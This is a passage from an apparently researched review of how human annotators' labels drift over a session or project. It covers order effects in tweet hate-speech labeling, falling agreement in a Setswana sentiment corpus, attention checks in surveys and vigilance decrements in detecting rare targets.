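All ten changes are negative, but only five are significant, and those five follow no obvious pattern. Hate-speech labels fell significantly only where the offensive-language question came first, so the first question might affect the second. But offensive-language labels fell significantly both in B, where that question came second, and in C, where it came first. Beck and colleagues conclude that fatigue or boredom is a possible cause, since annotators in every design labeled the same number of tweets. Design A needed half as many screens as the others but showed no clear difference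 from them, so the number of tweets seems to matter more than the number of clicks.

### Tweets tied to their positions

Beck and colleagues shuffled the tweets once within each batch, and all 15 people who labeled a batch saw them in that order. The labels at each position therefore cover a different set of 60 tweets. If the later tweets were slightly milder by chance, the line would slope downward even if no annotator changed. Random shuffling makes a large imbalance unlikely, but the standard error has to allow for a small one.

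The published standard errors do not seem to do so. For a straight-line fit to 44,550 independent yes/no labels, the textbook formula gives 0.00015 for hate speech and 0.00016 for offensive language, and these are the published values. But 15 labels for one tweet are far from independent, because people mostly respond to the same words. If *m* people label each tweet and *ρ* is the correlation between two people's labels for the same tweet, the standard error grows by a factor of

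√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Kern and colleagues measured agreement between three-person majority labels from different designs. Converting that agreement to the level of a single person gives a *ρ* of roughly 0.28 for hate speech and 0.43 for offensive language. With *m* = 15, the standard errors grow by factors of about 2.2 and 2.6.

After this rough correction, the change in offensive-language labels over a batch lies between a fall of 0.3 points and a fall of 8.5 points. For hate speech, the range runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 0.4, so the slope is no longer significant at the 5% level. The correction doesn't change the best estimates. The ten negative slopes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every design showed the same tweets in the same positions, and the chance effects of that one ordering could have pushed all ten slopes down.

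Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order limits what they can conclude about causes, and that a failure of randomization might explain the slopes. The slopes remained after they controlled for annotator, batch and design, but these controls don't address the problem because every annotator and every batch covers all 50 positions.

A reanalysis would need no new labels. The data card for *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2* lists an identifier for every tweet and annotator, the tweet's place in its batch, and the labels three people gave the tweet in an earlier project. A researcher could compute standard errors that account for repeated labels of the same tweet, and use the earlier labels to check whether milder tweets happened to appear later in the batches. Nobody seems to have published such a reanalysis. Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025),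 again describes the effect as significant but small. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators differ, cites the finding and lists item order among the influences its models leave out.

### The second pass through the same tweets

Annotators judged the same tweets early in one of designs D and E and late in the other, so the order in which the tweets were shuffled cannot distort a comparison between the two. Offensive-language labels were 4.6 points less common in the second pass, as already described, and hate-speech labels were 1.7 points less common, at 31.8% against 33.5%. Beck and colleagues' slopes would predict falls of 4.5 and 2.9 points over fifty extra positions, so the drops are about the size expected from a steady drift across 100 judgments.

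The trends within each pass fit the fatigue explanation less well. Annotators who answered the hate-speech question in their second pass began by applying the label at a rate of about 35%, essentially the same as the 34% among those who answered it first. Their rate then fell to 29% by the end of the batch. For offensive language, the second-pass rate was almost six points lower from the first tweet and barely changed afterwards. If fatigue from the first 50 judgments were the main cause, both labels should have started the second pass lower. A contrast with the hate speech annotators had just been looking for would explain why only the offensive-language rate started lower.

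In a small study, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which examples of antithesis in research papers they found annoying. Items came in random order, and 80 of them returned as hidden repeats. One annotator labeled two batches on different days. The rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each batch but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% among papers from 2026, so a straight line through both batches would misleadingly suggest a gradual rise. The repeats showed no clear trend either. This annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, and the other changed three in one direction and four in the other.

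### How earlier items change later answers

Even a well-measured slope need not come from fatigue, because people judge an item partly against what they have just seen. Mathur and colleagues tested this by predicting each label from two things, the label the same worker had given to the previous item and the correct or expert answer:

current label = baseline + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert answer + noise

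If labels depend only on the item, β₁ is zero. A positive value means labels resemble the previous one, as when a worker uses the last score as an anchor and adjusts too little from it. A negative value can come from contrast, where a good item makes the next look worse, or from the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a no is due after several yeses.

The negative values were substantial in two yes/no tasks, in which workers judged whether one sentence followed from another or which of two events came first. Among workers who didn't give every item the same label, a yes on the previous item lowered the odds of another yes by about 17% in the first task and 40% in the second. In a third task, where workers rated headlines for several emotions in turn, careful workers showed no significant effect. Mathur and colleagues suggest this may be because workers made six other ratings between two ratings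 of the same emotion.

Beck describes an earlier experiment in which annotators similarly found a tweet less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. But influence from one item to the next cannot by itself produce a decline over 50 positions, because in a random order a tweet at position 40 is as likely to follow a hateful tweet as one at position 5. After the first few items, this kind of influence adds noise to the labels but does not shift their average.

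In the Bing data, the influence of a judge's first label faded quickly. When the first label in a session was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect". Part of that increase is probably due to generous judges, who give high scores throughout. But the chance that a label matched the first one also fell steadily from the second label to about the tenth, which a judge's fixed generosity cannot explain. After the tenth label, the match was no better than chance. Because this effect disappears within ten labels, or about seven minutes at the pace estimated above, it does not explain scores that rise over hours.

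The influence of earlier items can explain a long decline only if it builds up. An annotator's idea of what counts as offensive might shift a little with every offensive tweet, so that the fortieth insult has to be worse than the first to be labeled offensive. Newell and Ruths (2016), in *How One Microtask Affects Another*, found effects that could accumulate in this way. Mechanical Turk workers wrote five descriptive words for each of ten images. One group's first five images showed food, while the other group's showed subjects such as dance or sport. The last five images were the same for both groups.

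Newell and Ruths used total variation distance, the share of one distribution that does not overlap with the other, to measure how much the answers to the shared images differed. They estimated it by training a classifier to guess from a worker's words which images that worker had seen first. A classifier with accuracy *η* implies a distance of at least 2*η* − 1. In the first experiment, the distance was at least 51%, which corresponds to a classifier that is right about three times in four. In a second experiment with different images, it was at least 31%, similar to the effect of telling workers the purpose of the study and making them confirm it.

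The second experiment also rotated the shared images so that each appeared in every position. The distance was 28% on the first shared image and still 12% on the fifth. Workers who had started with food pictures used the word "food" much less often and chose more specific words, such as "apple" and "cheese". Newell and Ruths suspect that once every picture shows food, workers no longer think it worth mentioning.

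If the same thing happens with tweets, mildly offensive ones would stop standing out in a batch where more than half are offensive, and annotators would flag fewer tweets without getting tired. This is only an analogy, because free descriptions leave much more room for change than a yes/no question. Newell and Ruths also measured an effect that was wearing off as the images changed, whereas a tweet batch keeps exposing annotators to offensive content. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some annotators mostly harmless tweets and others mostly offensive ones, then giving both groups the same final set. Fatigue should reduce flags in both groups, whereas a shifting standard should reduce them only in the group that saw mostly offensive tweets.

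### The answer that needs the least checking

The Bing judges and the tweet annotators both became more likely to find nothing wrong with an item. A judge usually has to find a fault before giving a page a low score, and an annotator has to notice a slur or work out an insinuation before flagging a tweet. Either can pass an item by simply not looking any further. Both drifts could therefore be mild satisficing, in which raters still read each item but search it less thoroughly.

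People do respond to how much effort an answer takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and Kreuter (2025) had 2,784 participants review suggestions presented as the work of an AI system. Participants corrected fewer suggestions when reporting an error also meant supplying the right value. That extra work was visible on the screen, whereas in the tweet study any extra work mostly was not. In designs B to E, yes and no each took one click, so any effort saved must have been mental. "No" is not always the quicker answer either, since an annotator can say yes to an obvious slur in a second.

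If annotators check less carefully as a session goes on, the flags they miss should be mostly on borderline tweets, where a careful second look makes the difference. Tweets that all three earlier annotators had called hateful should keep their labels to the end. Neither study has reported whether this happens. The public tweet data would allow this test, although the data card lists only a total duration for each annotator and no time for each tweet. For Bing, hidden repeats would show whether a judge who raises a score late in the day had overlooked a fault or had become less strict about it. Thomas and colleagues had no such repeats, but they cite research on other search judges who gave a different label to a near-identical document 15 to 24% of the time, and in some collections more often as the time between judgments grew.

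*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) found that in image labeling, fatigue within a shift was one of the main predictors that a worker would disagree with the majority, along with ambiguous images and differences between workers. For the study, a professional platform relabeled two public datasets using simple questions, such as whether an object is a pedestrian. Several workers answered each question, and the platform assigned the work at random, so harder images should not have piled up late in a shift. This result is closer to a decline in quality than the drift in the Bing scores or the tweet labels, because it compares workers with other people who answered the same question.

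## A Setswana sentiment corpus: agreement that falls from batch to batch

In the Setswana tweet corpus, agreement between annotators fell much further than any measure did in the Bing or Prolific data, but over ten weeks instead of one sitting. The three annotators were native Setswana speakers who were studying African languages as undergraduates and earned an hourly wage. They practiced on 65 tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements in between. From 14 March to 24 May, each then labeled seven batches of 500 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The software recorded the time of every label, so Abdulmumin and colleagues could look for causes that most dataset papers lack the data to examine.

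### Agreement by batch

Free-marginal kappa fell from 0.92 in Batch 1 to 0.60 in Batch 7, with more than half of the drop between Batches 4 and 5. Kappa for the whole corpus was 0.76, just above the conventional cutoff for "excellent", so the overall figure doesn't show the decline.

To convert these values to raw agreement, one has to know how many categories went into the kappa. The annotators had five labels, although the paper's section on limitations mentions four. The counts of disagreements offer a check. The 3,555 tweets with three labels each contain 10,665 pairs of labels. In 1,448 of these pairs one annotator chose negative and the other neutral, and in 420 the choice was between positive and neutral, so at least 1,868 pairs disagree. The overall kappa implies about 1,730 disagreeing pairs with three categories, 1,950 with four and 2,080 with five. Three is therefore impossible,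 and five matches the labels that the students used. With five categories,

P = 0.2 + 0.8κ

| Batch | Kappa | Pairs of labels that match | Tweets on which all three agree (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 94% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 86% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 71% | 57% |
| 7 | 0.60 | 68% | 52% |

If the students' errors were independent, a two-label model implies that each student's accuracy fell from about 97% to 80%. A model with four categories would give a fall from 94% to 70%, so the choice matters little. The two-label model gives only a rough idea of accuracy, because about 70% of the disagreements were between negative and neutral. By comparison, the Visual Genome workers who wrote image descriptions lost 1.3 points over the whole time they worked.

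However, the unusual value is Batch 1's high agreement. *AfriSenti* (2023), a collection of sentiment tweets in 14 African languages, reports free-marginal kappas from 0.41 (Algerian Arabic) to 0.66 (Hausa) for ten languages with three native-speaker annotators each. The comparison is loose because languages and topics differ, but all ten are more than 25 points below Batch 1. By this standard, agreement in the last three Setswana batches is ordinary, and the students' high agreement in March still needs explaining.

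### Tweet difficulty and speed

Harder tweets in the later batches could lower agreement even if the annotators did not change. Abdulmumin and colleagues tested two signs of difficulty, a tweet's length and whether a language-identification program classed it as Setswana, and found almost no effect. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest. It was 0.757 both for tweets classed as Setswana and for those classed as another language, usually the closely related Northern Sotho.

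These are crude measures of difficulty. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute much of the confusion between negative and neutral to indirect and ironic political comment, and even a short tweet in plain Setswana can be ironic. A batch with more political tweets would be harder, but neither measure would show it. The paper doesn't describe how the team assigned tweets to batches.

Faster labeling does not explain the fall in agreement well. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by Batch 6, but the largest speed-up came between Batches 1 and 2, when kappa was stable. Kappa fell most sharply later, after the pace had leveled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

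At 9 seconds a tweet, a batch of 500 takes about 75 minutes, and all seven batches take roughly ten hours of active labeling. Even if the true figure is twice that, these students spent far less time on the task over ten weeks than a Bing judge does in one.

### Runs of identical labels

An annotator who has stopped thinking may keep giving the same label, so Abdulmumin and colleagues measured each student's mean run length, the average number of identical labels in a row. It rose from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in Batches 6 and 7. The increase was steady for two of the students and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common for the same two students from Batch 5 onward, when kappa was lowest. Abdulmumin and colleagues take these longer runs as a sign of "autopilot" labeling.

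Runs also occur by chance, and their length depends on how evenly a person uses the labels. If each label is independent of the one before, and label *i* has probability *pᵢ*, then

mean run length = 1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

In the released dataset, 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. An attentive annotator who labelled tweets in those proportions would have a mean run length of about 1.6, and about eight runs of five or more identical labels in every 500 tweets. If the annotator came to see more tweets as neutral, the mix might shift to 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive. The mean run length would then rise to almost 1.9 and the number of long runs would double to about sixteen, even if the annotator still read and considered every tweet.

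The longer runs may therefore reflect a changed standard, and if two students changed theirs and the third did not, agreement would fall in the same batches. The runs could also be longer because later batches contained more tweets of one kind or placed similar tweets side by side. Or the students may have avoided repeating a label at first, as crowd workers did in the yes/no tasks that Mathur and colleagues analyzed, and later stopped.

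A researcher could narrow this down by shuffling one student's labels from one batch many times and comparing the run lengths with the real ones. Shuffling keeps the mix of labels but removes any dependence on the previous label, so only real runs longer than the shuffled ones could count as evidence of mechanical labeling. Placing similar tweets together would also produce longer runs, but it should do so for all three students.

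### The time between the first and last label on a tweet

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time that passed between the first and the last student's label on the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Pairs of labels that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
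| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet within minutes of one another have similar energy levels, read borderline cases similarly, and have done no other labeling in between that might shift their criteria.

The table doesn't fit this explanation well. Energy and criteria change over hours, so tweets labeled half an hour apart should have a similar kappa to those labeled within a minute. Instead, kappa drops by 18 points once the gap exceeds one minute, then stays level up to a day. The second group has only 120 tweets, but the drop is still more than five standard errors.

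The top row is also surprisingly large. All three students labelled 901 tweets, a quarter of the corpus, within a minute of one another. If two people start together, one taking 10 seconds a tweet and the other 11, they are a minute apart after 60 tweets. To stay so close, the students must have worked at the same time and in the same order, and they probably often waited for one another or restarted together.

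The students were unanimous on all but about 20 of those 901 tweets. Independent annotators rarely agree that often on sentiment. For *NaijaSenti*, a corpus of tweets in four Nigerian languages, Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues (2022) had three new annotators relabel a random sample of 200 tweets. The new majority labels matched the original ones on 75% of tweets in Hausa and 85% in Yorùbá, with the other two languages in between, even though a majority vote should be steadier than one person's label. If the line between negative and neutral is as ambiguous in Setswana as Abdulmumin and colleagues argue, three rested people in the same mood should still disagree about it fairly often.

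The simplest explanation for a kappa of 0.98 is that the students sat together and talked about the tweets, or saw one another's screens. According to the paper, they worked "independently and asynchronously" and had no access to each other's labels. Even if the software hid the labels, students in the same room could have conferred. The timestamps don't prove that they did, and Abdulmumin and colleagues don't discuss the possibility.

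### Fatigue, drifting standards, exams or shared sessions

Fatigue within a session is the weakest explanation for the fall in agreement. As the project went on, the students split their batches into more sittings with longer rests, so they should have been less tired in May than in March. Abdulmumin and colleagues don't report agreement by position within a sitting, although their timestamps would allow it. They favor a broader loss of engagement, which they think produced both the faster labels and the lower agreement. The students may well have grown bored with the project after 2,000 tweets, and a night's sleep would not have restored agreement lost to that boredom.

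The students' standards may also have drifted apart. The paper describes group discussion of disagreements only during training, so each student's line between negative and neutral could have shifted independently for two months. If so, the new disagreements should be mostly between those two labels, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they were. Its analysis reports that confusion between negative and neutral intensified in the later batches, while its discussion describes that confusion as stable and attributes the fall in agreement to more confusion across all pairs of labels. Repeating some tweets without telling the students would have shown directly whether a student's standard had moved, but no student labeled the same tweet twice.

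The timing matches the academic calendar well. The students labeled Batches 1 to 3 during two weeks of normal lectures. Batch 5 overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines at the end of the first quarter. Batch 7 took a month, and two of the students finished it on 24 May, the day before a pre-exam restriction on non-academic activities began. Abdulmumin and colleagues use these dates to explain why the time between different students' labels on the same tweet grew. The busier schedule may have affected the labels by making the students careless, or by stopping them from meeting to work together.

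If the students had been working together, the quality of their labels may not have declined at all. Shared sessions would explain the very high agreement in March, the sharp drop at one minute, and the return to an ordinary level once the students worked apart. The advice to employers would also change. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all annotators finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together online. But if annotators confer, joint sessions would raise kappa because the labels are no longer independent, so kappa would not be evidence of quality.

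The published figures can only partly separate these explanations, because time span and batch number rise together. On average, the three labels on a tweet came less than a day apart in Batches 1 and 2, and more than 20 days apart in Batch 7. Abdulmumin and colleagues do not compare short and long time spans within the same batch. Batch number alone cannot explain the 0.98 for the 901 tweets labeled close together in time. Those tweets would fill almost two batches, but Batches 1 and 2 each reached only about 0.92, so annotators must have agreed more on them than on other tweets from the same batches. Time span does not explain everything either, since kappa in Batch 7 is five points below the figure for all tweets labeled more than a day apart.

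The public dataset, Data Science for Social Impact's *setswana-sentiment*, contains 3,555 tweets with metadata for each annotator, so agreement on tweets labeled in step can be compared directly with agreement on the rest without new labels. If agreement within Batch 5 is as high as in earlier batches for tweets labeled in step but low for the rest, boredom and drifting standards become much less likely explanations. If it is low for both, they become more likely. Conferring and a shared context would still be hard to tell apart, because both predict high agreement on tweets labeled in step.

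### Change between batches and change within a session

Kappa fell by 32 points over the 3,000 tweets between Batch 1 and Batch 7, or about one point per hundred tweets. This rate can't be used to infer a decline within a sitting, such as a five-point loss for an annotator who labels 500 tweets at once. In the Visual Genome data, by contrast, a flat line over weeks could hide a decline that recurred every day.

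*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of annoying antithesis in research papers, shows how easily the mistake can arise. Its two annotators each labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than". One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels jumped between batches. A regression of that annotator's labels on position estimates that the odds of an "annoying" label were 2.5 times higher at the end of the work than at the start (p = 0.07), but the whole slope comes from that jump.

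Even the step is uncertain, because it amounts to about 14 of 250 uses from 2026 papers in the first batch and 40 of 400 in the second, a difference of roughly two standard errors. It could also have causes other than tiredness, since both annotators were authors of the study and labeled the second batch after the team had analyzed the first.

The 40 hidden repeats in each batch measure change within a batch more directly. One annotator gave the same label both times to 76% of them and the other to 84%, and few of the changes involved "annoying". This is good evidence against a large drift within a batch but weak evidence against a small one, because fewer than one in ten uses were labelled "annoying" and the 80 repeats contain only a few of those.

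One annotator felt that the phrase grew more annoying each time, but this person's rate across successive fifths of the work was 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8%, with no upward trend after the first fifth. In a later set of 400 uses, which mixed in papers written by language models, the same annotator's rate for 2026 papers rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the other annotator's fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. Labels can evidently shift in either direction between occasions, and fatigue is only one possible reason.

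Agreement also fell overall in the earlier NaijaSenti corpus, which Muhammad and colleagues tracked over 30 batches of 1,000 tweets in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. They had expected their annotators to improve with experience. The drop was smallest in Igbo, and agreement stayed at or above 0.5 throughout only in Yorùbá. The paper plots agreement, but its text gives no values for the first and last batches, so the size of the fall is unclear.

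The annotators met after each batch to discuss the tweets to which they had given three different labels, and the team revised the guidelines as it went. Agreement fell despite these discussions. Because of the revisions, annotators followed somewhat different rules in later batches than in the first. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Cohen's, can fall when the mix of labels changes, even if raw agreement holds steady.

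Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators relabel a few training tweets at the start of every batch. Annotators would be fresh each time, so a change in those labels would show that their standards had shifted over the weeks. Relabeling a similar set at the end of a sitting would also measure change within that sitting, which the exam calendar and a shift over weeks could not explain.

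## Attention checks and the detection of rare targets over time

Few labeling projects repeat enough items to measure how a rater's consistency changes during a session, but many already use attention checks, which take only a few seconds each. Checks spread evenly over a session could show whether raters are still reading after an hour.

### What a check can detect

Survey researchers call an answer careless when the person did not base it on the content of the question. Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, mention a well-known check for carelessness, the statement "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", which any attentive person should strongly disagree with. Other checks tell people which answer to select.

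Careless people pass some checks by luck. If a share *q* of raters are not reading, a guess succeeds with probability *g*, and everyone else passes, then

pass rate = 1 − q(1 − g)

When the check is a choice between a coherent answer and nonsense, a rater who isn't reading passes half the time (*g* = 1/2). A fall in the pass rate from 98% to 95% then means that the share of raters who aren't reading has risen from 4% to 10%.

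An attention check early in the task also misses people who become careless later. Welz and Alfons describe "partially careless" respondents, who start out attentive, lapse at some point and stay careless until the end. Suppose 1,000 people label tweets for an hour. Fifty never read the tweets, and another 100 stop reading after forty minutes. A check on the first screen can catch only the fifty, so the labels the other 100 give in their last twenty minutes are treated as attentive work.

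### Pass rates at different positions

To measure how attention changes during a task, researchers have to randomly assign people to see the same check either early or late. Few pass rates from such experiments have been published, and most of those come from surveys.

The polling company YouGov put an attention check in a survey that took about eight minutes. The check told respondents to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested", and then asked how interested they were in politics. Half of them saw it after about 30 seconds and the other half after about five and a half minutes. Late placement raised the chance of passing by about seven percentage points, although YouGov had expected more failures late in the survey.

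Five minutes is too short for much fatigue, so this result is weak evidence about an hour of labeling. It is still surprising that the pass rate was higher on the late check. Some inattentive people probably quit before they reached it, but dropout is unlikely to account for the whole difference. If the early pass rate was between 60% and 90%, about 7 to 10% of respondents would have had to quit in those five minutes, and all of them would have had to be people who were going to fail. Perhaps people need a minute or two to settle in. Removing a line break between the instruction and the question also raised the pass rate by about seven points, mainly on small screens, so a trivial layout change had as much effect as moving the check.

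This sensitivity to layout makes it risky to compare one check with another. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* reports a survey in which 4% of respondents failed the first attention check they reached and 24% failed the second. Attention may have dropped sharply during the questionnaire, which took about 14 minutes in a pilot, or the second check may have been harder. Because the researchers used the checks to filter people out, most of those who failed the second had presumably passed the first, so passing an early check guarantees little about later responses.

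A late check can also be very easy. *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of Mechanical Turk workers, included an instruction to select "Satisfied" near the end of its survey. Between 95.7% and 98.8% of workers did so, depending on the sample, although about a fifth of each sample failed at least one of the survey's four checks.

*Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) provides the largest randomized evidence, from five surveys with 15,159 respondents. The researchers randomly placed various quality measures early, in the middle or late. The effects of position were generally modest, and they varied in direction and by type of item. This is good evidence that attention doesn't collapse over an ordinary survey. It is weaker evidence about labeling, because surveys usually change subject as they go, while an annotator may answer the same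 question several hundred times.

### Questionnaire length and the quality of later answers

Survey researchers have more often looked at the answers themselves. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) varied the stated length of a web survey and the position of its questions. When questions came later in the survey, people answered them faster, wrote less in reply to open questions, and varied their answers less across items in a grid.

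All three changes suggest less effort, but none shows that the answers became less accurate. People also speed up with practice, and a shorter reply may still contain the main point.

*Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of the people Galesic and Bosnjak invited started the survey when its stated length was 10 minutes, 65% when it was 20 and 62% when it was 30. People who accept a long task may be more patient than those who accept only a short one. If so, comparing long and short tasks will understate how much length affects any one person.

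Telephone interviews also provide evidence of a decline. In *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length*, Roberts and Eva conclude that quality was lower for later questions in interviews of about 30, 45 or 60 minutes in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland.

Several later experiments found little or no effect. When Hanson and colleagues compared versions of the European Social Survey that took about 50 and 35 minutes to fill in, the shorter one did not clearly improve data quality. *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare* describes a household survey that randomly placed its questions about assets either near the beginning or about an hour later. Across the whole sample, people reported as many assets, with the same value, in either position, even though listing assets is tedious and tired respondents had a reason to leave some out. An exploratory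 analysis did find differences among larger households and people with little education.

Two papers seem to contradict each other. In *Will the questions ever end?* (2021), Bowling, Gibson and colleagues found that people answered more carelessly as they worked through a questionnaire. In *Stop With the Questions Already!* (2022), Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone ran two experiments, with 244 and 461 participants, in which they randomly placed a set of scales at the beginning or end of a questionnaire with more than 300 items. Each participant also recruited someone who knew them well, usually a romantic partner in the larger experiment, to describe their personality, attitudes and behavior. If participants had become careless, their late answers should have matched these descriptions less closely. In both experiments, the scales performed about equally well in either position.

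Both findings can be true if only a minority lapse. If 10% of participants answered at random by the end, a correlation of 0.50 between participants' answers and the other person's description would fall to about 0.45. With roughly 230 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so a comparison on any one scale would probably miss the drop.

Such a minority does less harm to a survey than to a labeling project. Each respondent counts once in a survey average, but a few busy workers often produce most of a dataset's labels, so a lapse by one of them may affect thousands of labels.

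Welz and Alfons developed a method called CODERS to estimate when each person lapsed, if at all. A neural network learns to summarize everyone's answers as a few underlying traits and then reconstructs each answer from that summary. Attentive people's answers should be fairly predictable from their other answers, while random ones should not be. For an item with *L* answer options, the reconstruction error is

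error = ((given answer − reconstructed answer) / (L − 1))²

If a person answers 5 on a five-point item, the error is about 0.02 when the network predicts 4.5 and 0.56 when it predicts 2. CODERS also measures long runs of identical answers and repeating patterns, which a bored person may produce without answering randomly. It then looks for a point in each person's responses where these measures change abruptly, and limits how often it wrongly flags attentive people. Researchers can keep the answers before that point and treat the later ones as missing.

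CODERS would have to be adapted to work on labels. A personality questionnaire has several items for each trait, so a person's answers predict one another, but a rater's label for one tweet is little help in predicting their label for the next. The predictions would have to come from other raters' labels for the same item. The method is also designed to detect an abrupt change, so it may miss a rater who slowly becomes less careful.

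### Why people miss rare targets

Attention research offers more direct evidence of decline. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and look for occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich and colleagues recount.

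The vigilance decrement typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It appears sooner in harder tasks. If labeling follows the same course, comparing the first hour with the second would miss most of the decline, and fitting a straight line to a four-hour session would make an early drop look like a steady decline across the whole session.

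This curve describes group averages, and individuals rarely follow it closely. The timing of the decline also depends on how performance is measured. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 participants look for targets while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. The decline began at different times on different measures of performance.

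Detection does not always decline over time. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which mammogram readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall, and suggest that the high stakes may explain this, since a miss in a laboratory task has almost no consequences. One critic has argued that the decline is largely a product of laboratory conditions, where people are given a dull task they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found similar declines in realistic conditions.

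*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) tested whether the rarity of targets matters. Participants watched dots move along visible paths toward an object in the middle of the screen. Normally a dot turned away before it reached the object. When one failed to turn, the participant had to press a button before it hit. Each block lasted 110 seconds and contained 32 dots in the color participants had to watch and 32 in a color they could ignore. The conditions each lasted about half an hour and differed only in how many dots failed to turn.

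| Condition | Targets per block | Missed in the first block | Missed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent targets | 16 of 32 | 29% | about 17% from the fifth block onward |
| Rare targets | 2 of 32 | 40% | up to 76% by the final block |

Correct responses also became faster when targets were frequent and slower when they were rare. Both conditions lasted half an hour, so time spent watching the dots cannot by itself explain the rise in misses.

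Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues warn against relying on any single block in the rare condition, because each block had only two targets. A participant could miss only 0%, 50% or 100% of them, so the 40% and 76% figures are rough. The difference between the conditions is more certain, with evidence that participants missed rare targets more often from the fourth block onward.

Practice may explain some of that difference, since after five blocks participants had seen 80 targets in one condition and only 10 in the other. But it doesn't explain why the participants who saw fewer targets got worse, because less practice would only slow their improvement.

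Participants may also have become more cautious about pressing the button as they learned how seldom a dot failed to turn, a possibility that miss rates alone can't rule out. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies have consistently linked the decrement to a more cautious criterion and to lapses of attention, but only some have found a loss of sensitivity.

Such a decline would barely lower overall accuracy. With 2 targets among 32 dots and no false alarms, a rise in misses from 40% to 76% lowers accuracy from 97.5% to about 95.3%. A person who never pressed the button would still score 93.8%.

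### Raters who look for rare flaws

Screening AI answers for occasional dangerous advice is much like the rare-target condition. Preference rating is closer to the condition with frequent targets, because the rater has to choose between two answers on every item. Screeners may therefore get worse over a session while preference raters do not.

Labeling differs from these experiments in ways that should reduce the decline. A text stays on the screen until the rater responds, whereas a dot reached its turning point after about 1.2 seconds. Hemmerich and colleagues also note that people can perform better when they control the pace of a vigilance task. And a rater usually has to click something for every item, even if the answer is nearly always "no problem". But clicking may not be enough to keep people searching. In experiments where people search a picture for a rare object, they become quicker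 to say it isn't there.

Many annotation jobs require workers to make a choice on every item while also watching for something rare. Late in the day, a preference rater may still easily pick the clearer of two answers but miss an invented citation in it. The rater's agreement with others might not fall, because most pairs contain no such error.

However, rarity does not explain every case in which annotators flag fewer problems over time. Prolific annotators marked more than half of the tweets as offensive, yet their use of that label fell about as much, in relative terms, as their use of the less common hate-speech label.

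Detection of subtle targets declines more over time than detection of obvious ones. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one item in five was a target. After ten minutes, detection had fallen from 97% to 93% for high-contrast targets and from 95% to 83% for low-contrast ones. An employer who tested people only on the high-contrast targets would have seen a third of the decline that occurred on the low-contrast ones, and most attention checks are even more obvious than those high-contrast targets.

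Gold items with subtle errors would be a better test, but they change the task. If 2% of a rater's items contain a real error and the employer plants errors in another 10%, errors become six times as common. The rater will probably stay more alert and catch a larger share of them than in ordinary work, so the measured detection rate will be too high. Employers could use this effect to keep raters searching, but they could not assume that the detection rate would stay the same once they removed the planted errors.

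*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studies how similar different AI models' answers are, gives a small example of the limits of obvious checks. Eight annotators compared pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, rating overall similarity in one round and meaning and form separately in a later round. In each round, each annotator saw 33 or 34 ordinary pairs and a few extra items, including catch items, which were pairs of identical answers that should have received the maximum score.

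All 16 catch judgments in the first round received a 5, the maximum. In the second, 15 of 16 received a 5 for both meaning and form, and one received a 4 for both. This single slip is no evidence of a decline, because one slip in 32 judgments is as likely to fall in the second round as in the first. The perfect first round doesn't prove that slips are rare either, since annotators who slipped on 17% of catch items would still get 16 in a row right about one time in twenty. The rounds also took place on separate occasions with different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how attention changes within a sitting.

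The ordinary pairs were much harder to judge than the catch items. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.33 for meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity, though it was 0.61 for form. Annotators can see at a glance that two texts are identical, so they could have become far less careful about the ordinary pairs without failing a catch item.

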